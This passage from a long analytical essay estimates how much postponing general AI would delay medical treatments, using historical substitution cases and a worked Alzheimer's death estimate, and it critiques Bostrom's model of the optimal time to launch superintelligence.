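In this example k is 4, so true odds of 1 to 2 look like odds of 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real value of k, but it is probably greater than one, because a treatment that never arrived leaves few records and no inventor to interview. Critics of regulation, however, tend to cite drugs that arrived years late, so a collection of those cases would be biased the other way.

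Some cases are missing from the record because the restricted route led nowhere. In 1988, as Cook-Deegan describes, the US government stopped funding transplants of fetal tissue for Parkinson's disease. In 1993, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to lift the legal restrictions on fetal research. Early results had encouraged many doctors, but when researchers compared the transplants with sham surgery, in trials published in 2001 and 2003, they found no clear overall benefit, and some patients developed uncontrollable movements. Although the moratorium had seemed to waste five years, it delayed a treatment that didn't work well enough to use, so D was zero. It may still have delayed useful knowledge about how to transplant cells.

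Many historical restrictions were also too weak to close a route. From 1980, the US government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because its rules required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Private clinics continued the work using patients' fees and donations, and the government lost the ability to supervise them. The stem cell limits also left room for privately funded research. A short delay after such a policy is little evidence of how long the delay would be under a treaty that let inspectors stop a training run anywhere in the world.

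### General AI as an input to many routes

General AI differs from these cases because researchers could use it for almost any disease, and for engineering as well. Researchers had to compare an mRNA vaccine only with other vaccines against the same virus. Postponing general AI would mean a separate N and a separate delay for each treatment it might have produced.

Recombinant DNA is the closest of these cases to general AI, since biologists used it to make many products. One was growth hormone, which children who lacked it used to receive from the glands of corpses. The United States stopped supplying that hormone in April 1985, after some recipients died of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The FDA approved a recombinant version that October. If the pause of the 1970s had lasted a year longer and delayed every later product by a year, people with diabetes would have kept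 using pig insulin for another year, and the children would have had no safe supply of growth hormone for about eighteen months instead of six.

A delay to the recombinant hepatitis B vaccine would have done less harm, because doctors had had a vaccine made from infected people's blood since 1981, five years before the recombinant one, although supplies were limited. An estimate of the harm from a longer pause based only on insulin would have missed the harm to the children. Similarly, a good substitute for general AI in weather forecasting is almost no evidence that one exists for research on Alzheimer's disease.

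Finding substitutes for everything at once would also be harder. In 2020, governments could direct enormous sums and thousands of scientists towards a single virus, but they could not do this for a thousand diseases because all of them would draw on the same supply of scientists.

On the other hand, postponing general AI would disrupt current research less than these restrictions did, provided that the rules left biologists' existing tools alone. Ullrich had to destroy his bacteria, and American stem cell scientists had to build separate laboratories. General AI does not exist yet, so biologists would lose nothing they now use, and most would not have to change direction. The narrower routes could therefore continue at their present speed, whereas scientists who have to leave a familiar method usually lose time before producing anything with a new one.

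If general AI were slowed, researchers would lose its help in finding new routes. Yamanaka's discovery, made without general AI, gave medicine a source of cells that hardly anyone had expected in 2001. If general AI could often make discoveries of that kind, a slowdown would postpone many of them.

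## How quickly scientists and inventors change direction

Substitution speed is how quickly researchers, money and equipment can produce results on another route after one closes or slows down. Axel Ullrich lost about two months when he had to repeat his insulin work with a different DNA carrier, but a physicist retraining as a cell biologist would lose years.

Scientists and inventors change direction in stages. A funder can move money within weeks, but hiring people takes months. The new hires then have to learn the field and get access to laboratories, instruments and data before they produce results. These stages overlap somewhat, but even a well-funded project has to go through all of them.

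The table shows why the lag matters. It uses the main example, in which the narrower route takes a median of 20 years and a policy postpones general AI's treatment from year 10 to year 15. The policy starts now, but the narrower route's yearly chance of success changes only after the lag.

| Lag before the change | Expected delay if the chance doubles | Expected delay if it rises by a quarter | Expected delay if it falls by a quarter |
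|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

With no change, the expected delay is 3.2 years. Doubling the narrower route's chance of success would therefore help patients greatly if it happened at once, but hardly at all if it took ten years. A lag also reduces the harm if the policy damages narrower research.

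### The price of a new topic

The NIH lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted grants to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He measured how closely each topic matched scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up a well-funded topic far from their own work, they must think the grant isn't worth the switch.

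His estimates of that cost are high. Myers (2019) calculates in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, his summary of the research, that a scientist would change direction by 30% only if they expected roughly $4 million. That is far more than the NIH's common grants provide, and each targeted competition had only about $2–3 million to award. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change that Myers considers small would cost an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds.

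Familiarity with a topic affected scientists' decisions to apply much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being among the 1% of scientists whose work best matched a topic had about 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

Moving 1,000 scientists by 30% at $4 million each would cost $4 billion, nearly a tenth of the NIH's annual budget, but much of that money would still pay for useful research. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

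The change might not last. Myers compared scientists who won funding with scientists who didn't, where the proposals were equally good but unrelated budget limits gave them different chances. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the NIH's chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A government that wanted scientists to stay in a new field for a decade would probably have to keep paying them.

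These estimates describe scientists who could have continued their old work. An AI researcher whose company had to stop training frontier models wouldn't have that choice, and might change direction for much less. The figures are more useful for judging how hard it would be to draw biologists away from a crowded line of research. If better Alzheimer's drugs depend on getting amyloid researchers to study other targets, a modest increase in grants may not be enough.

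### What researchers lose by moving

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents to study what happens to researchers who change subject. It scored how far each paper moved from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. For patents, it compared areas of technology. Scores run from 0, for the same mix as before, to 1, for no overlap.

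The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely they were to produce a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached that level, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar decline, and the penalty for moving has grown over the past five decades.

People may change subject because their work is going badly, which could explain the penalty. To test this, the team looked at researchers who moved in response to outside events. Some had built on findings that other scientists later retracted, and had to find something else to do. Others turned to Covid-19 when the pandemic began. The penalty appeared in both groups. Covid papers attracted unusually many citations, but researchers who had moved furthest from their own fields did worse than those who had moved less.

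Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a paper helps patients. A newcomer's useful result may go unnoticed because specialists don't know the author. Citations to one paper also can't show how good its author will be after five years of practice. But the study gives a good reason not to treat a thousand AI researchers new to biology as equal to a thousand biologists.

Younger people have less to unlearn, but changing fields may still set them back. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that, for applicants to doctoral programmes outside their previous discipline, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Those who switched and enrolled were also about 11% less likely to graduate at any given point in their studies, and they didn't make up for this with unusually influential publications.

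These penalties are fairly small, so a government could probably redirect new students more cheaply than established scientists. The students would take longer to produce anything, because a science doctorate usually takes five or six years. The applicants may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and the results might not hold at other universities.

### When the cotton stopped

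Inventors can respond much faster when the new problem is close to what they already know. In 1860, British mills got 77% of their cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War began the following April, and the Union navy's blockade cut exports from the South. British textile output fell by as much as half. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres and seeds that were harder to remove.

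In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) studied how British inventors reacted. According to his 2014 manuscript, he collected patents from 1855 to 1876 and sorted them by type of machine. Three types mattered most for Indian cotton: gins that remove seeds, machines that open up compressed fibres, and carding machines that take out dirt. He compared these with 19 other types of machine for preparing and spinning fibres.

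Patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to the others during the war. Their share of all the patents he compared rose from 4–6% to more than 15% and peaked in 1863. Inventors also paid to renew more of these patents after three years, so the increase didn't consist only of worthless ideas.

In the first year, inventors mostly made simple improvements, many of them to parts of existing machines. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, received 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines already in use. New gins took longer, and patents for them peaked in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow had apparently never made a gin before the war, but it went through four designs in four years.

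The new machines reduced the waste from Indian cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of it in 1862, compared with just under 10% of other cotton. By 1866–68, the waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%. Five years of intense invention had therefore closed between a third and slightly more than half of the gap.

The waste figures are rough because Hanlon had to infer them from national totals. The patent evidence is stronger, since the war was a sudden shock from outside the industry and the British government hardly intervened. But conditions were unusually good for fast substitution, because Britain had a large textile engineering industry and a manufacturer could see within days whether a gin damaged the cotton.

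Expectations probably helped too. Many people thought the South would never grow as much cotton without slavery, so a machine for Indian cotton looked like a good investment even if the war ended soon. AI researchers would have much less reason to retrain if they expected a policy to last six months. A policy that lasted longer, or that people believed would last, should move more effort to narrower research.

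Inventors also concentrated on the largest substitute. Brazil and Egypt supplied cotton too, but each had only about 3% of the British market, too little to justify much new machinery. Similarly, money leaving general AI would probably go to research on cancer and other common diseases before rare ones.

Other crises have produced similar bursts of invention. In *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Clancy describes a sudden rise in the share of American patent applications about remote work after Covid-19 began. He also discusses how the US economy seems to have turned towards saving energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In both cases, buyers immediately wanted the substitute.

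A delay to general AI would create less pressure than the cotton shortage did. During the shortage, mills closed and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked reduced hours. If general AI came five years later, hospitals would not run out of anything. Patients would wait longer for new treatments, which drug companies already have strong financial reasons to look for. Hanlon's study is therefore better evidence of how fast inventors can respond than of how strongly they would respond to an AI policy.

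### Moves from frontier AI into science

Some people have already left the leading AI companies to work on biology and materials. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, has started Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory in the United States for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. It has raised $215 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). In July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug discovery company that had no name or product (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*).

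Materials research has attracted similar moves. In 2025, Liam Fedus, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs with $300 million. Orbital Industries, which also uses AI to look for new materials, raised $50 million in 2026, according to Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026).

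Investors can move quickly, since they discussed a $2 billion valuation for Wang's company before it had a product. But the four sums add up to about $765 million, or about 2% of the $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in 2025. Specialised AI for science receives far less money than general AI, although four deals are too few to calculate the exact ratio.

The comparison looks very different if it includes all narrower research. Drug companies spend well over $200 billion a year on research and development. Moving $10 billion a year from general AI into medicine would add at most 5% to that spending, though it would be thirteen times the sum of those four deals.

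The same is true of staff. The NIH says it supports more than 300,000 researchers, so 3,000 people from frontier AI companies would add only 1% to that number. They could matter much more in a small field such as protein design, where their skills are scarce.

These moves don't show how many frontier researchers would follow if their current work became illegal. Journalists report on well-known people who raise hundreds of millions, and are less likely to notice an engineer who joins a university laboratory. People also move in the other direction, and DeepMind's decision to break up its AlphaFold team shows that AI companies can reassign their own science teams.

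Meta shut down its protein research group in 2023. Former members founded EvolutionaryScale and released ESM3 in June 2024, about a year later. This gives some idea of the shortest possible lag, because they changed employers and funding but kept the same subject and built on models they already understood.

### What a slowdown would add and take away

A policy that stopped frontier training would free people and a great deal of computing power. Much of the computing power might not help biology, because the largest biology models need so little of it. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The time it would need to repeat Evo 2's training is

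$$\frac{2.2\times10^{24}}{4\times10^{19}} \approx 55{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or roughly 15 hours. If researchers lack data on which drug targets work in people, another month on the cluster won't supply it. The extra chips could be useful for simulating how molecules behave, or for running existing language models as research assistants.

Few people would move to biology laboratories during a pause like Irving's, because companies would keep their staff for other work. A long ban would release more people, but some would go into finance or ordinary software, where they could earn good salaries without learning a new science.

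But narrower research borrows inventions from general AI, and these would become rarer if companies stopped working on general models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 for translating text. AlphaFold 2 used a related design to win the main protein prediction contest in late 2020. Diffusion models became a leading way to generate images after a paper in 2020, and by the end of 2022 biologists were using them to design proteins.

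But these examples also suggest that a method takes two or three years to reach biology. Biologists would still be adopting today's methods in the first years of a slowdown, so most of the loss would come later.

Similarly, if AI companies bought fewer chips, biologists could probably rent existing ones more cheaply at first. But chipmakers would then have less money to develop the next generation, and after some years everyone would be using slower hardware than they otherwise would have.

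Investors could do damage sooner by withdrawing their money. Some fund AI drug companies because they are excited about AI in general, and a ban might frighten them away, as Jesse Gelsinger's death frightened investors away from gene therapy. But investors who can't put money into frontier AI have to put it somewhere, and the deals for Weil and Wang suggest some would choose science.

I think a slowdown of up to about five years would barely hasten or delay most treatments, provided the rules exempt biology. The people and money it freed would add little to medical research, and few of the lost methods would have reached patients by then anyway. Specialised AI might gain slightly. In a ban lasting decades, the lost methods and chips would probably matter more, because researchers would change fields only once while the losses would grow every year.

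The evidence for this is weak because the studies of scientists and cotton machinery concern people reacting to something other than a slowdown in general AI. A ban could do much more harm if it caused a general collapse in technology investment, while a government could do much more good by spending the savings on medical research.

### How long until redirected work pays off

People who keep their subject or adapt familiar machines can reasonably expect their first useful results in one to three years. EvolutionaryScale took about one year, and Hanlon's new gins took closer to three.

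Researchers who have to learn a new field probably need three to seven years. Three years is close to the time that AI methods have taken to reach biology, and seven allows for a doctorate and a first independent project. This range is mostly a judgement, since the pivot penalty measures how much worse newcomers' papers do but not how long newcomers take to catch up.

New drugs take much longer. A team might need one to three years to form and learn the work, then 30 months to reach its first test in people, as Insilico did with rentosertib. Clinical development usually takes another 10 years, so the drug would reach patients after about 14 or 15 years. A fast project might take 10 years, and a team that starts in an unfamiliar field could need 20.

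In the main example, most drugs from redirected research would therefore arrive around year 15 or later, when the postponed general AI would deliver its own treatment. Funding trials of existing drugs could help sooner. Nobody would need to retrain as a biologist, and a drug ready for Phase III could reach patients in about four years if its trial went as quickly as rentosertib's should.

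## From years of delay to lives: a worked estimate

Most drugs from redirected research would arrive too late to make up for a postponement of general AI. The delay for patients therefore depends mainly on how soon the narrower research already under way would succeed. This section estimates that delay for one outcome, a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, and then converts the delay into a number of lives.

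### Choosing the endpoint

In 2012, the US government set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025. A year later, health ministers from the G8 countries set the same deadline for finding a cure or a "disease-modifying" treatment, one that changes the course of the illness. In 2023, the FDA approved lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid and slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months. This arguably met the ministers' goal two years early, but the US government clearly missed its goal.

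The endpoint here is stricter than the ministers' wording. A treatment counts as halting the disease if patients who start it at an early stage decline no faster over the next three years than healthy people of the same age. The estimate uses the date of the first full approval by a major regulator. The treatment doesn't have to restore lost memories. General AI might make that possible one day, but it would need a separate estimate.

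### Setting the ranges

Both routes have to find a drug that works and then test it. Clinical development now takes about 10 years on average, but a drug that halted the disease would be easier to test than lecanemab. Its effect would be nearly four times as large, and the number of patients a trial needs usually falls with the square of the effect size, so a trial would need roughly 130 patients instead of lecanemab's 1,795. Regulators would still want a larger group to check for rare side effects, and each patient would have to take the drug for years. Eight years is a reasonable central estimate for trials and approval, with a range of 5 to 12.

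Suppose general AI arrives in nine years, takes one more year to find the drug, and trials take another eight. G is then 18 years from now. The people who run AI companies expect general AI much sooner, and many other researchers expect it much later, so the range for finding the drug is 3 to 25 years.

Past programmes give a starting point for N. Forecasters call a set of similar cases with known results a reference class. For each of six diseases, the table lists the time from the discovery of a cause to a treatment that stopped the disease or greatly slowed it in most patients.

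| Disease | Cause or first gene identified | Treatment | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | 1983 | 1996 | 13 |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1995 | 2016 | 21 |
| Hepatitis C | 1989 | 2013 | 24 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 1989 | 2019 | 30 |
| Parkinson's disease | 1997 | None | 29 so far |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1991 | None | 35 so far |

Researchers had four successes in a total of 152 years of searching, or about 2.6% a year. At that rate, the median wait from now would be 26 years. With only four successes, the 95% range for that median runs from about 10 years to nearly 100. The median is also probably too short for Alzheimer's, because the four successes are famous and each of those diseases has a single known cause, a virus or a faulty gene. A central N of 33 years allows for this, with a median of 25 years to find the drug and then eight years of trials. The range for finding the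 drug is 10 to 60 years.

Coverage is 80% in the central case because a drug from narrower research might halt only some forms of the disease. The last input is the chance that general AI would find such a treatment at all. Amodei would put it very high and Javorsky much lower, so the central value is 70% with a wide range.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until general AI would find the drug | 3 | 10 | 25 |
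| G, with eight years of trials | 11 | 18 | 33 |
| Median years until narrower research would find the drug | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| N, with eight years of trials | 18 | 33 | 68 |
| Coverage | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that general AI would find a treatment | 30% | 70% | 90% |

### How far to trust such forecasts

The reference class can't help estimate when general AI will arrive, because nobody has built one before. People usually use expert panels and forecasting platforms instead. A panel asks specialists for the year by which they think an event has, for example, an even chance of happening, and reports the median answer. A platform such as Metaculus lets anyone forecast, decides in advance how each question will be settled, and scores forecasters afterwards, so it can give more weight to those with good records.

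Panel forecasts are sensitive to wording. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2060. When they repeated the survey a year later, the date was 2047. In the second survey they also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like almost the same question, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

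Forecasts of AI progress have been poor even over a few years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' models did so in July 2025. In 2026, superforecasters told the institute that another Millennium problem had a 10% chance of being solved that year, which also seems to have been too low. These are only two questions, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should sometimes happen, but both misses were underestimates.

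Medical forecasts, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and there is still no approved vaccine. Nobody has a good record of forecasting either subject several decades ahead, because almost no forecasts of that length have reached their target dates.

Someone correcting for both errors would move the estimated date for general AI earlier and the date for the narrower route later. They should also lower the estimated chance that general AI finds a treatment, since that estimate is partly a medical forecast.

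### The delay in years

Because both routes need the same eight years of trials, the trials cancel out, and only the time needed to find the drug matters. Let g be the number of years until general AI would find it, m the narrower route's median, c the coverage and s the chance that general AI would succeed. If the policy leaves narrower research alone, the expected delay, weighted by benefit, is

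$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s\left[c\,\frac{m}{\ln 2}\left(2^{-g/m}-2^{-(g+\Delta)/m}\right)+(1-c)\,\Delta\right]$$

With the central values, a two-year postponement delays the treatment by 1.1 years on average, and a ten-year postponement by 5.1 years. The table shows the effect of varying one input across its range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input varied | Delay from a 2-year postponement | Delay from a 10-year postponement |
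|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 years | 5.1 years |
| Chance that general AI finds a treatment, 30% to 90% | 0.5 to 1.4 | 2.2 to 6.6 |
| Narrower route's median, 10 to 60 years | 0.8 to 1.3 | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| General AI's time to find the drug, 25 to 3 years | 0.8 to 1.3 | 3.8 to 5.9 |
| Coverage, 100% to 50% | 1.0 to 1.2 | 4.6 to 5.8 |

The estimate depends most on the chance that general AI would find a treatment at all, because the delay is proportional to that chance. This input also has the least evidence behind it. People who argue about lost cures tend to argue about when general AI will arrive, which matters less in this estimate.

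The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If the errors are independent, a standard way to combine them is to square each input's effect on the delay, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about 0.3 to 1.5 years for the two-year postponement and 1.5 to 7 years for the ten-year one. With every input at its most or least favourable value, the ten-year postponement's range would widen to 0.4 to 8.6 years.

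Correcting for the usual forecasting errors changes the estimate surprisingly little. If general AI would find the drug in 3 years and the narrower route would take a median of 60 years, postponing general AI by ten years delays the drug by 6.5 years. But if the assumed chance that general AI succeeds is also lowered from 70% to 50%, the delay is 4.6 years, close to the original estimate.

Three other changes would each alter the 5.1-year delay. It would rise to 5.4 years if general AI could also cut three years from the trials. It would fall to 4.7 years if there were a one-in-ten chance that a drug already in trials halts the disease. It would rise to 6.1 years if badly drafted rules cut narrower research's yearly chance of success by a quarter for the ten years of the policy.

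### From years to lives

The number of deaths caused by the delay is

$$\text{deaths a year} \times \text{effectiveness} \times \text{uptake} \times D$$

The World Health Organization counted about 1.8 million deaths from dementia in 2021. Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60 to 70% of dementia cases, so it causes perhaps 1.2 million deaths a year. That number will grow as populations age. In one widely used projection, the number of people with dementia rises from 57 million in 2019 to about 153 million in 2050. If deaths rise in proportion, Alzheimer's will kill about 2.5 million people a year by 2044, the central-case date for G.

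Effectiveness is the share of these deaths that the drug would prevent among people who take it. It would be below 100% even for a drug that halts the disease, because some patients would start taking it too late. Suppose it is 60%.

Uptake is the share of patients who get the drug, and it usually starts low. Combination therapy for HIV arrived in 1996, but by 2003 only about 400,000 of the roughly 6 million people who needed it in poorer countries were receiving it. The estimate should still use the long-run level of uptake, because a delay pushes back the whole rollout, including the later years when most patients have the drug. If uptake would eventually level off at 60%, each year of delay eventually results in extra deaths equal to 60% of a year's preventable deaths, however slowly uptake rises.

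If effectiveness and uptake are both 60%, each year of delay leads to about 900,000 additional deaths. The two-year postponement then means about 1 million lives lost, and the ten-year postponement about 4.6 million. Varying only D across its ranges gives 0.3 to 1.4 million for the two-year postponement and 1.4 to 6.5 million for the ten-year one. The other inputs add to the uncertainty. A year of delay would lead to 400,000 additional deaths if effectiveness and uptake were both 40%, and 1.6 million if both were 80%.

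A life saved here usually means a few more years for someone in their eighties, who would then die of something else. Counting deaths also leaves out a large part of the benefit, since people with Alzheimer's often need constant care for years before they die.

Most of the people who would die because of the delay are now healthy and in their fifties and sixties. Someone already diagnosed typically lives another four to eight years, so in the central case they would die before either route delivered the drug.

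### Multiplying all deaths by the postponement

The common shortcut is to multiply Bostrom's figure for all deaths, 170,000 a day, by Δ. The table compares the shortcut's assumptions with those of the Alzheimer's estimate.

| | Shortcut | Alzheimer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 62 million, from every cause | 2.5 million |
| Share prevented in the long run | 100% | 36% |
| Chance that general AI delivers | 100% | 70% |
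| Narrower research | Never delivers in time | Has a median of 33 years and covers 80% |
| Delay from a 10-year postponement | 10 years | 5.1 years |
| Lives lost to a 10-year postponement | 620 million | 4.6 million |

Most of the difference in the last row arises because Alzheimer's is only one disease. For a fair comparison, we can apply the shortcut to Alzheimer's alone. Multiplying 2.5 million deaths a year by ten gives 25 million, more than five times the estimate of 4.6 million. There is no good reason to expect the same ratio for every cause of death, because narrower research has a much better record against heart disease than against Alzheimer's, and nobody has yet slowed ageing in people. If the ratio did hold for every cause, the 620 million would shrink to about 114 million, which is still nearly two years' worth of all the world's deaths.

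The shortcut also counts deaths from murder, car crashes and war, which general AI might reduce but is very unlikely to eliminate. It assumes that the number of deaths each year stays constant and that general AI doesn't kill anyone. It still holds if cures arrive a fixed time after general AI, because that lag doesn't change D.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom uses the daily death toll to introduce his argument, but his conclusions come from a model of individual life expectancy. In its simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant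 rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the end of ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

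Few people advocate never building superintelligence, so the versions that allow for waiting are more relevant. In these, people die at a constant yearly rate μ₀ of 1/40 until the launch and at μ₁, or 1/1,400, after a successful one. Safety research meanwhile reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Bostrom's equations imply that people live longest on average if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

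$$p^* = \frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\mu_0+r}$$

If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. At a risk of about 20%, another year of safety work lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so waiting also deprives about 2% of people of the benefits. Once the risk is below p*, waiting does more harm than good.

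The table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to wait, depending on the risk of launching today and how fast that risk falls.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
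| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, the launch is soon safe enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting doesn't help much. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31.4 years, as a commenter found by recalculating it. The published paper's figure of 14.3 years is wrong.

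These waits assume that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. Adding the eight years of trials from the Alzheimer's example hardly changes the waits. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait goes from about 8 months to about 9. Leaving out trial time is therefore a minor flaw in this model, but trials matter a lot when the two routes need different numbers of them.

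A more detailed version starts before general AI exists and begins the pause once it does. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first months after that, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before widespread use. He adds that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

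### If death rates fall without general AI

When Bostrom models death rates falling without superintelligence, they fall as soon as general AI exists but before anyone launches it. The table compares the best pauses in one of his eight scenarios. In that scenario, general AI arrives in five years, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, and the fast early gains follow. People value life after the launch twice as highly as life before it.

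| Risk if launched today | Deaths stay at today's rate, future discounted by 3% a year | Deaths plummet, 3% discount | Deaths plummet, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

The waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because, in the model, safety progress slows at those points. An end to ageing would justify only about six more months of waiting for someone who thinks the risk is 20%, but another 20 years for someone who thinks it is 80% and discounts the future lightly. Bostrom says the pauses lengthen, though "not dramatically so", which describes the middle column better than the last one.

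When Bostrom posted his paper online, one commenter asked where the probabilities were for a biotechnology breakthrough in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. The commenter said the paper models safety progress in great detail but treats the most reasonable alternative way of saving lives as a side calculation. Another reader replied that the paper does model falling death rates. The commenter answered that it works out what would follow if death rates fell, without estimating how likely that is.

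The objection is correct. In effect, the main results put the chance of such a breakthrough at zero, and the two tables of falling death rates put it at 100%.

In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people alive today. He noted that this progress has been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He didn't give a probability.

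### Adding a probability for the narrower route

In the simplest version of the model, this takes one extra number. Let q be the chance that a person alive today would live to receive the same rejuvenation from narrower research. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 40(1 − q) + 1,400q years, and launching now is better than never launching only if

$$x < (1-q)\left(1-\frac{40}{1400}\right)$$

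The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87% if q is 10%, and to 49% if q is 50%. It falls this fast because a catastrophe would also kill the people narrower research would have saved.

For the choice of when to launch, suppose that narrower research has a constant yearly chance h of achieving rejuvenation. Once it succeeds, people already have 1,400 years ahead of them, and in this version nobody has a reason to take any risk. Working through Bostrom's equations with this addition, the risk at which to launch becomes

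$$p^* = \frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\mu_0+h+r}$$

The table gives the resulting waits for three of his cases, assuming that the breakthrough hasn't come first.

| Median time to rejuvenation without general AI | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 100 years | 1.2 years | 9.9 years | Launch now |
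| 50 years | 1.6 years | 10.3 years | 8 months |
| 25 years | 2.5 years | 11.2 years | 25.5 years |

When safety improves by 10% a year, the narrower route adds less than two years to the wait, even with a median of 25 years. When safety barely improves, as in the last column, the narrower route can change the answer completely, because waiting gives narrower research time to make the launch unnecessary, even though it does little to make the launch safer.

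Choosing a row is hard because the six diseases above are no guide to rejuvenation, which would mean preventing nearly all the diseases of old age at once. A median of 25 years seems very optimistic, and even 100 years might be optimistic. If so, the missing probability matters much less than the risk of catastrophe and the speed of safety research, unless safety research is barely progressing.

Curing one disease would have almost no effect on the model's result. Alzheimer's causes about 2% of deaths, so halting it would lower the yearly death rate by 2% at most. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 8 months to 10. If narrower medical research halved the overall death rate straight away, the best wait would be 6.6 years. A government that hoped to reduce the deaths from a long pause would therefore need progress against many causes of death, or against ageing.

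### Whose lives count

Other critics reject the model's premise that only people alive today count, which makes human extinction bad only because it cuts their lives short. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the premise settles the answer in advance, because if only the present generation matters and only AI can make it immortal, humanity should obviously gamble on AI.

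Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, but he thinks it could be part of a more plausible ethical outlook, so it is worth knowing what it implies. Several of his earlier papers start from the interests of all future generations instead. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

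The results change a great deal if people care even moderately about future generations. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by a tenth, from 1,120 years to 1,008, and cuts the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from about 19% to about 6%. The model therefore gives only weak support for an early launch in this case.

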